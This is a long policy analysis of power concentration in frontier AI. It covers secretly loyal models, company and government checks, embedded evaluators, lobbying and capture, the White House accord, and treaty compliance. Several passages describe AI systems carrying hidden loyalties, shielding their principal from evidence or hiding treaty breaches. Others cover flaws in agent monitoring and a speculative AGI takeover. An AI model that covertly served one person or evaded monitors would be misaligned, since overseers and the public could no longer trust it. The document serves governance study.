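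This is an argument about incentives, and the commentary gives no example of an administration planting a loyalty. Its nearest precedent is the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful. The episode shows that governments pressure technology companies, but removing posts is much easier than secretly changing a model, and far more people can see the result.

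The commentary proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, either inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or in a new body with similar protection. A president appoints the head of the GAO for 15 years but cannot dismiss them, so the office would be fairly safe from direct pressure. A Congress loyal to the president could still cut the office's budget or ignore its findings, which is a good reason to publish them where possible. According to the commentary, companies might welcome such tests because they could then truthfully tell an official that a planted loyalty would be detected. Today's audits cannot guarantee that, but even a moderate chance of exposure might discourage an official from asking for one.

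A one-party state probably has nowhere to put an equivalent evaluator, because its legislature, courts and auditors all answer to the leadership whose interests the evaluator would have to investigate.

### Checks inside a company or agency

Several checks can reveal hidden loyalties and undisclosed plans. Each needs someone who does not depend on the person under scrutiny.

| Check | What it can catch | Who must be independent of whom | How failure shows |
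|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules for legitimate use | Orders outside the stated purposes | Whoever interprets the rules, of whoever wants to use the model | Exceptions that appear only after a breach |
| Control over changes | Unapproved edits to models or training data | The approver, of the person proposing the change | Versions nobody can account for; frequent emergency overrides |
| Logs of senior people's requests | Instructions to plant a loyalty or plan an abuse | The keeper of the logs, of the people in them | Gaps, exempt accounts, models that run outside the system |
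| Whistleblower protection | Plans that written records miss | The recipient of a report, of the person it accuses | Dismissals after reports, or years without any report |
| Disclosure of financial interests | Shares, side payments and job offers | The keeper of the register, of the people on it | Journalists find interests that the register lacks |
| Independent audits | Hidden behaviour and unsupported safety claims | The auditor, of the developer and of any government with a stake | Access refused without explanation; reports that never criticise |
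| Embedded outside evaluators | Differences between stated and actual practice | The evaluators, of the company's leaders | A shrinking scope, heavy redactions, late reports |

Published rules come first because an auditor cannot judge whether a use is legitimate until someone has defined legitimate use. The rules should specify who may instruct the strongest models and for what purposes. They should also forbid anyone, including the chief executive or the head of state, from giving a model an undisclosed loyalty.

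Even clear rules can fail when the people they restrain also interpret them. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on when a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI said in its defence that the wording was ambiguous, but two outside critics thought it was clear. No independent body could settle the question before OpenAI released the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that such frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who has the authority to decide. When a framework doesn't specify this, the chief executive will usually decide in practice.

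Controls on changes to an AI system are meant to guard against tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems as possible culprits. Insiders have legitimate access and know the systems, but their permissions limit what they can do, and they risk criminal prosecution. Both limits are weaker for a chief executive, who can widen their own permissions and may be on good terms with the people who decide whom to prosecute.

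A company could require two people from different reporting lines to approve every change to a model's weights, training data or training software, with no exception for executives. It could also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each approved version, so that an auditor could later check that the model in use was the one the company had approved. These measures would catch unapproved changes, but a change with a hidden purpose could still be approved if the second person didn't understand it or didn't feel free to refuse.

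Logs of requests to AI systems become more useful as AI takes over research. Someone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would probably have to tell an AI system to do it, in words a person could understand. An auditor can read such a request far more easily than a model's internal activity. But executives' requests also contain trade secrets and legal advice, so companies will resist handing over everything. Software could instead flag requests to alter a model's loyalties, avoid monitoring or bypass the law, and an outside reviewer would open only those. The flagging software should come from a different supplier than the model, since a secretly loyal model might protect whoever it serves.

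Companies do not yet fully monitor even their own AI agents. In July and August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the safety group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new flaws, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

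Whistleblowers can report things that logs don't record, such as a private conversation about hiding a model from the board. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious AI risks when they report a danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must also regularly inform their officers and directors of the reports, but leave out anyone a report accuses.

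Audits also depend on this protection. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company's ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

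Automation weakens this check because it removes the people who could report wrongdoing. AI systems could in theory report unlawful orders instead, but developers are wary of that. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems that included whistleblowing and published the results in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Their wariness is reasonable, since a model that reports people on mistaken suspicions could do a lot of harm. No developer is known to have given its models a trustworthy outside body to report to.

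Financial disclosure covers both the people who run a system and those who inspect it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against other significant commercial dealings between evaluators and the companies they assess. This conflict is easy to see because both firms have made it public, but financial disclosure does not expose someone who wants power and has taken no money for it.

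### Audits and the laws that require them

How much an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors who had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors have only that level of access.

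An auditor also has to be willing to disagree publicly with the company it audits. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the section on AI research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. One critical review does not prove that METR is independent, though a series of wholly favourable reviews would have been a reason to doubt it.

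So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to admit auditors. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

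Once the Illinois duty applies, a developer that refuses to admit any auditor will be violating the law as well as breaking a promise. But the developer commissions the audit, and a compliance audit only checks whether the developer meets its existing obligations. If those obligations don't cover who may instruct a model or whom it may serve, a developer could pass even if its best model was under one person's control.

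New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois requires an outside audit, but the New York act is not known to require one. Neither state can audit federal agencies or the armed forces, where the executive branch has the least reason to investigate itself.

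### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Most outside tests have examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has since taken on embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the argument. The argument is still a good one, and it applies even more strongly to concentration of power, because a model that a few insiders keep for themselves never reaches a pre-release test.

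In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least quarterly and clear ways to escalate concerns.

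Anthropic has come closer to its pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators much less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval before it can publish.

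OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
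- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Zvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall far short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't see the company's internal chat, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job in Amodei's description. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the evaluators' teams and can choose which employees they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but anyone can check both objections against the terms in the announcements.

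The rules on publication matter just as much. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. By contrast, in the July and August review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

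OpenAI and its evaluators have not described any task that looks for loyalty to the company's own leaders. Apollo tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, but a chief executive who ordered such a loyalty might see it as consistent with those intentions. The same access and tools could help an evaluator find this kind of loyalty if the evaluator had a mandate to look for it.

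SE Gyges (2026) rejects the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The concern about staffing also has some support from the Hugging Face investigation, in which three researchers spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. If such agents ran on the models of the company under investigation, a secretly loyal model might review the evidence against itself.

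The most serious of these objections is that the evaluators' access can be revoked, because a leader who planned to misuse a model could send them home. But if the evaluators had promised a public report every quarter, outsiders would notice when one didn't appear. A missing report can warn outsiders even when the evaluators can't stop anything themselves, provided that a court, legislature or regulator is prepared to act on it.

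### When a signatory has a concealed interest

A government that signs a safety agreement makes promises on behalf of ministries, companies and AI systems, and it cannot keep those promises if any of these bodies or systems secretly serves someone else. Suppose a government agrees to limit the training of new models and sets up an agency to monitor its companies. The agency uses an AI system to read their electricity and chip records, but the system is secretly loyal to the head of one of the companies. It doesn't report an illegal training run, so the agency certifies that the companies are complying, and the foreign minister passes the certificate on in good faith.

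When another country discovers the breach, it will struggle to tell whether the government cheated or was itself deceived. A government that cheated has a strong reason to claim it was deceived. The distinction matters because sanctions might deter a government that cheated, whereas a deceived one needs evidence and perhaps technical help.

Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their orders. It is not usually responsible for what a private company does if it neither directs nor controls that company, and private companies hold most of the compute. A safety agreement could close this gap by making each state answerable for frontier AI projects on its territory, whether or not it knew what they were doing. That would sometimes punish an honest government, but it would also give every government a reason to look for concealed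 interests at home.

The principal could also be a foreign state. If one party planted a loyalty in the systems that another party used to monitor its own companies, it might know more about that country's compliance than the country's government did. It could hide breaches by a company it favoured, or save the evidence until an accusation would be useful.

Suspicion alone can also damage an agreement. An accusation of secret loyalty is easy to make and hard to disprove, so a party that wanted to leave could use it as an excuse. A government could answer the accusation more easily if it had already told its partners who can instruct and alter the systems its compliance depends on, which second supplier's model checks those systems' work, and which body outside the leader's chain of command receives reports of tampering.

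## How to trace political leverage over the rules

Companies can also influence AI rules openly, which is easier to trace than a concealed interest because American law requires them to report much of what they spend on it. Political leverage is the ability to use money, access, dependence or threats to change what a government decides. It affects which limits a government will propose when negotiating a safety agreement and how willing it is to enforce them later on its own companies.

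### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $300 million and be worth $900 million to 150 million households. The country would gain overall, but each company would lose $60 million, enough to justify hiring lobbyists, while each household would gain $6, too little to justify spending an evening reading the bill. The five companies can also easily agree to share the cost of a campaign, whereas a household can leave the work to others and still get its $6 if the rule passes.

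The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971, arguing that industries often want to be regulated because the state can do things they can't do themselves, such as keep out competitors. AI companies could therefore capture policy either by blocking a rule or by getting one that mainly hurts their rivals.

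The public sometimes wins, usually when many people become angry about the same thing at once. In an exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Few politicians will ignore numbers like these just before an election. But officials may spend years writing the detailed rules after a law passes, and companies will still be following the process after most voters have lost interest.

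### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports the quarterly amounts below from the companies' filings. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives the first-half figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* lists most of the lobbying subjects.

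| Company | July–September 2026 | Earlier spending | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $640,000 in all of 2024 | Export controls, competition policy, quantum computing |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 | Export controls, children's online safety, data centres' electricity costs |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 | Cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, copyright, antitrust protection |

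These amounts add up to $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, gives about $7.5 million for the same three companies and quarter. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but that doesn't obviously explain a difference of $1.7 million, so the lower figure is safer. The trend is clearer than the total, as POGO found that the three companies' spending rose 61% in a year. Older technology companies still spend more, with Meta alone spending $5.9 million in the quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

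The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show whether the lobbying worked. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that the subjects listed in a filing don't show whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision. For example, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Such protection could help companies warn each other about a dangerous model or agree to keep prices high.

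Much more money goes into elections, and most of the AI industry's share goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, supports light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, supports stricter rules. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* identifies the main dispute between such groups as whether a single national system should override state AI laws.

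According to NDTV Profit, Public First, which supports stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and its opponent Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But people who own or run AI companies supplied much of the money on both sides, and the campaign for stricter rules depended partly on a company that those rules would restrain.

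The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator behind the state's AI law who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million spent for or against him by the two networks. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. He lost, although his side spent nearly twice as much. It is hard to tell from the result whether the money against him was decisive, but other legislators now know that writing an AI law might lead opponents to spend heavily against them.

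Success rates are also a poor guide. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were running in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Donating to a candidate who is certain to win doesn't change the result, but it gains the donor access. Access can be enough to stop a law, because stopping one is much easier than passing one. Most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can always defeat it. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore be easier for lobbyists to block than an ordinary bill.

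Official records miss part of this influence. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Elon Musk, who controls xAI, put more than $445 million into the election. Little of that would appear in a search for AI spending, but a president or senator who owes a victory partly to Musk will probably take his calls about AI. The method also works only where such records exist, and China has no comparable public register of lobbying.

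### Staff, drafts and suppliers

Companies also gain influence when their people move into government. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy, has four leaders, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). One of them, Scott Kupor, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. His background doesn't show that he favours the firm, and a government that hired nobody from the industry would understand the technology poorly. An assessor should find out whether such officials still own shares, whether their decisions affect a former employer, and how soon they can return to work there.

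It is often harder to observe how rules are written. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to prepare a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished on time, but the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Several leading AI companies had not seen the details before a briefing, which is some evidence that they did not write the framework. Even so, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to the secrecy, arguing that Congress needs the framework while it writes its own rules and that the public has to be able to oversee how the government reviews models.

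A government that depends on one supplier may hesitate to regulate it, even if the supplier never threatens it. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered an expansion of America.gov, which will use an AI chatbot to guide people through federal services that have more than 100,000 users a year. If only one company's model could run the chatbot, officials would have to consider the effect on the service before ordering the company to withdraw the model.

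A government has more freedom when it can choose among several AI suppliers. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a supply chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The government could do this partly because other companies sold comparable models.

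### The argument about China

In Washington, companies and politicians who oppose AI regulation can argue that restraint would give China the lead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the administration's plan to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying that September, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins."

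The argument about competition with China is strong against a rule that would stop American training runs while Chinese ones continued. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents or admit auditors, which takes a frontier developer little time. It doesn't apply to a limit that binds both countries if each can check the other's compliance. Someone who opposes unilateral limits because of China should therefore be open to a verified mutual one. If they reject that too, they may doubt that verification can work, or their real objection may not be China.

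### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is about a page long.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent them from hacking other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the clause on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. An internal team must check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator must check it independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and must make sure the company fixes any problems.

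Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The reports go to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to send them to the government or the public. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors, so he might remove a committee that displeased him. The controls also would not catch a chief executive who misused a perfectly obedient model.

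Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that breaks its promise therefore faces no automatic consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was already investigating several AI companies, can act against deceptive business practices, so it might have a case under existing law if a company falsely advertised that it was complying.

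On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set some dates. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February. No deadline has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies are keeping the accord. The first useful evidence will be the names of the auditors and whether they sell anything else to the companies they audit.

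The accord's terms suit the companies well, as they would if capture had occurred. But the administration had rejected sweeping federal legislation before the signing and may have wanted a weak accord without any persuasion. Governments often settle for voluntary promises when they cannot pass a law, and Joe Biden also got voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. Crowell & Moring say the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes many of the accord's principles. The accord would look more like capture if the signatories cited it as a reason to reject the bill, and less so if they supported making those principles binding.

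### The June 2026 export restriction

The government also has leverage over companies, and through them over other countries. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from others on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

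Fable 5 had been public for less than a week. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against uses such as finding security flaws in software. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around those safeguards. The company described the problem as narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. Two days earlier, it had called for the government to have power to block models with unacceptable risks.

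Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says the order followed a warning to senior officials from an unnamed American company. If that company competed with Anthropic, it had a commercial interest as well as a possible security concern. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. The order came while the government and Anthropic were still in dispute over military uses. Outsiders can't rule out either a real security fear or a wish to punish the company, though the exemption for organisations that defend critical infrastructure fits the security explanation fairly well.

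Part of the order's legal basis was the risk that China's or Russia's military intelligence services might obtain the technology, but the restriction covered citizens of every other country too, so a close ally had no special protection. The order also took effect without a negotiation in which an ally could have objected. Some organisations may not have known that they depended on the models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for software that automatically sent requests to the models.

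The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how American officials promised allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" while rejecting global governance. The restriction, which came four months later, also undermined that promise, because a country doesn't have sovereign control of a model that another government can switch off.

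An ally can reduce its exposure by finding out which of its systems rely on an American model, testing a second supplier under another jurisdiction, and keeping an open-weight model on its own computers. The open-weight model may be less capable, but nobody abroad can withdraw it. Until an ally has done these things, it has a reason to avoid angering Washington, which could make it reluctant to accuse an American company of breaking a safety agreement.

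The episode is also mildly encouraging for anyone designing such an agreement, because the US government took a frontier model off the market within a day, without a new law. But the government stopped access to the model rather than its development, so Anthropic still had it. One cabinet secretary signed the letter, and an official could use the same power to enforce a treaty, help a favoured competitor or punish a company that refused an improper request.

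### Real concern or protection for incumbents

AI companies sometimes ask for rules that the simplest version of the capture argument would not predict. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from regulation in exchange for working with the government, according to Exame. By September 2026, it was calling for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported California's bills on independent checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. In October, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

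Employees have pushed in the same direction. Staff at AI companies signed a letter in favour of pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier development, even though many of them own shares that might lose value as a result. After Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group, though he had given it the same amount earlier in the year.

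These companies may want rules because they and their staff are worried about what they are building. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one, so it has good reason to want a rule for everyone. Or established companies may want rules that only they can afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat" that keeps competitors out. Some plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development.

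Support for an AI safety rule can come from both concern about safety and a wish to limit competition. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists" behind bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists wanted less drinking, and the bootleggers wanted less competition. An AI company can employ people with either motive, and one executive can have both.

Some facts would still make one explanation more likely than the other. If a rule applies only to very large developers, as Illinois's audit law does, they are unlikely to support it as protection from start-ups. Their support for an expensive licence that every developer must buy would be more suspicious. If a company supports national rules only when they override stricter state laws, those rules might leave it with fewer obligations than before.

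A company's response to a rule that goes against it is better evidence of its sincerity than its general support for rules. Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, then objected days later when the Commerce Department restricted its own. These positions may be consistent, because Anthropic complained about the evidence and the procedure. But a company can nearly always find fault with a procedure used against it. Accepting an adverse decision after seeing the evidence and losing an appeal would be a stronger sign of sincerity.

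The evidence about the companies' motives is mixed so far. Anthropic has faced consequences for some of its positions, including the Pentagon blacklist, but it also presents itself as the safer supplier, so stricter rules might help its business. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is recent, and its president has financed a group that wants light regulation. An assessor can judge a rule without knowing these motives, because a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether a rule it backs will work or will entrench the company.

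### How to test a rule for capture

1. **Compare the drafts.** Put the published versions side by side and mark changes in definitions, thresholds, deadlines and penalties. Then check which companies asked for each change. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by approved private bodies some protection in lawsuits. A company's support for that version would mean something different from its support for a version without the protection. Similar wording in a company's proposal and the final rule doesn't prove capture, since it may simply be good wording. A change that weakens the rule and that only one company wanted needs a better explanation. If nobody has published any drafts, the assessor should count that against the rule.

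2. **Ask who is exempt.** Exemptions may cover small companies, older models, military use or models that a company keeps for itself. One that spares newcomers usually makes capture by incumbents less likely, while one that happens to fit a single large company makes it more likely. The White House accord covers only its six signatories, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon. The June export restriction later exempted "trusted partners", which left officials free to favour some organisations over others.

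3. **Ask who checks.** The assessor should find out who hires, pays and can dismiss the checker, and who sees the full report. The accord and the Illinois law both let the developer commission its own audit, whereas the European Commission can evaluate a frontier model itself, which gives the developer the least control over the result.

4. **Ask who could block enforcement.** Follow an imaginary breach from the first report to the penalty and list everyone who could stop the case. An official might decline to open it, a minister might intervene, a legislature might cut the regulator's budget, or a supplier might warn that a government service would fail. For each of them, ask what they would lose if the case went ahead. The accord has no case to block, because it provides no penalty.

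A rule can do badly on one of these questions and still be useful. The worst combination is a checker that depends on the company and an enforcement process that one of the company's allies can stop. The public would then probably not hear of a breach, and even if it did, the regulator could not act.

For an international agreement, the test has to cover each country's domestic law as well as the treaty. Two governments could agree to exchange reports of serious incidents, and one of them could then pass a law that exempts companies from reporting incidents with models they use only internally. That government could truthfully say it had shared every report it received, even though its partner had heard nothing about the most capable systems.

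## How to judge whether a concentrated power would sign and comply

A government can sign an agreement that it intends to break. It can also comply with one it dislikes because the consequences of a breach would be too severe. Whether it complies depends on what its decision-makers would gain and lose by cheating.

### A simple model of compliance

Suppose a party gains G by cheating and loses L if its partners detect the breach, which happens with probability p. On average, cheating is worth G − pL, so a party that cares only about this average complies when pL is greater than G. If G is 10 and L is 40, the party complies when the chance of detection is above 10/40, or 0.25. These numbers, like all the others in the model, are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real AI agreement.

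The loss from a breach can include sanctions, but much of it usually comes from the end of cooperation. If the agreement is worth 4 a year to a party, and its partners would refuse to deal with it for ten years after a breach, the party would lose 40 from that refusal alone.

Where power is concentrated, the person who decides may receive much of the gain while others bear most of the loss. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the party as a single actor with one set of interests.

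| Who decides, and on what terms | Gain | Average loss if detection is certain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country as a whole | 10 | 40 | Above 0.25 |
| A leader who gets half the gain and bears a tenth of the loss | 5 | 4 | Above 1.25, which is impossible |
| The country as a whole, if a successful cheat escapes punishment three times in four | 10 | 10 | Above 1; at exactly 1, cheating breaks even |
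| A leader who gets half the gain and bears half the loss | 5 | 20 | Above 0.25 |

No inspection can deter the leader in the second row, because deterrence would require a probability of detection above 1. A leader could be in this position if trade sanctions mostly hurt people who had no say in the breach, while the leader keeps the secretly trained model. A penalty aimed at the leader would help; in the last row, the leader bears half the loss, and the threshold returns to the ordinary 0.25. Partners can shift some of the loss onto the leader by freezing the leader's own assets, but domestic opponents can shift far more by voting the leader out or bringing a prosecution. If the opposition is weak, the leader still bears little of the loss, much as in the second row.

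Concentration also makes a breach easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 insiders, somebody will almost certainly report it, but with ten the chance is just under 10%. It takes 29 insiders for leaks alone to raise the chance of detection above 25%, and a project that had replaced its engineers with obedient AI might have fewer. The number needed in practice is probably higher, because insiders don't decide independently and one frightening dismissal can silence all of them.

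The third row describes cheating that could win a decisive advantage. A country secretly trains a superintelligence, with a three-in-four chance that the system makes it too strong for anyone to punish, even if its partners discover the cheating. Threatening to end cooperation would then fail too, because the country would no longer need partners. Detection helps only while the others can still respond, so p here should be the chance of detecting the cheating in time, which depends on the verification methods.

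How often would a cheat escape punishment this way? Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, might pull far enough ahead to become a de facto world government. Forethought calls this speculative and points out that other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed for chipmaking, until the project shared its models. If a cheat escaped punishment only one time in ten, the average loss would be 36 and the threshold 0.28, hardly worse than in an ordinary agreement. But leaders act on what they believe, so if they keep hearing that the winner takes everything, the agreement becomes harder to enforce even if the claim is false.

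States that an agreement excludes or does not benefit have little to lose if it collapses (their L is close to zero), so almost any gain from building their own AI outweighs that loss. Forethought expects countries outside a leading project to be more likely to steal its models, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes if they fear that the project will end up ruling them. Forethought recommends giving these countries major benefits and credible reassurance that they would keep their sovereignty. A small group that nobody at home can restrain would find it very hard to give that reassurance.

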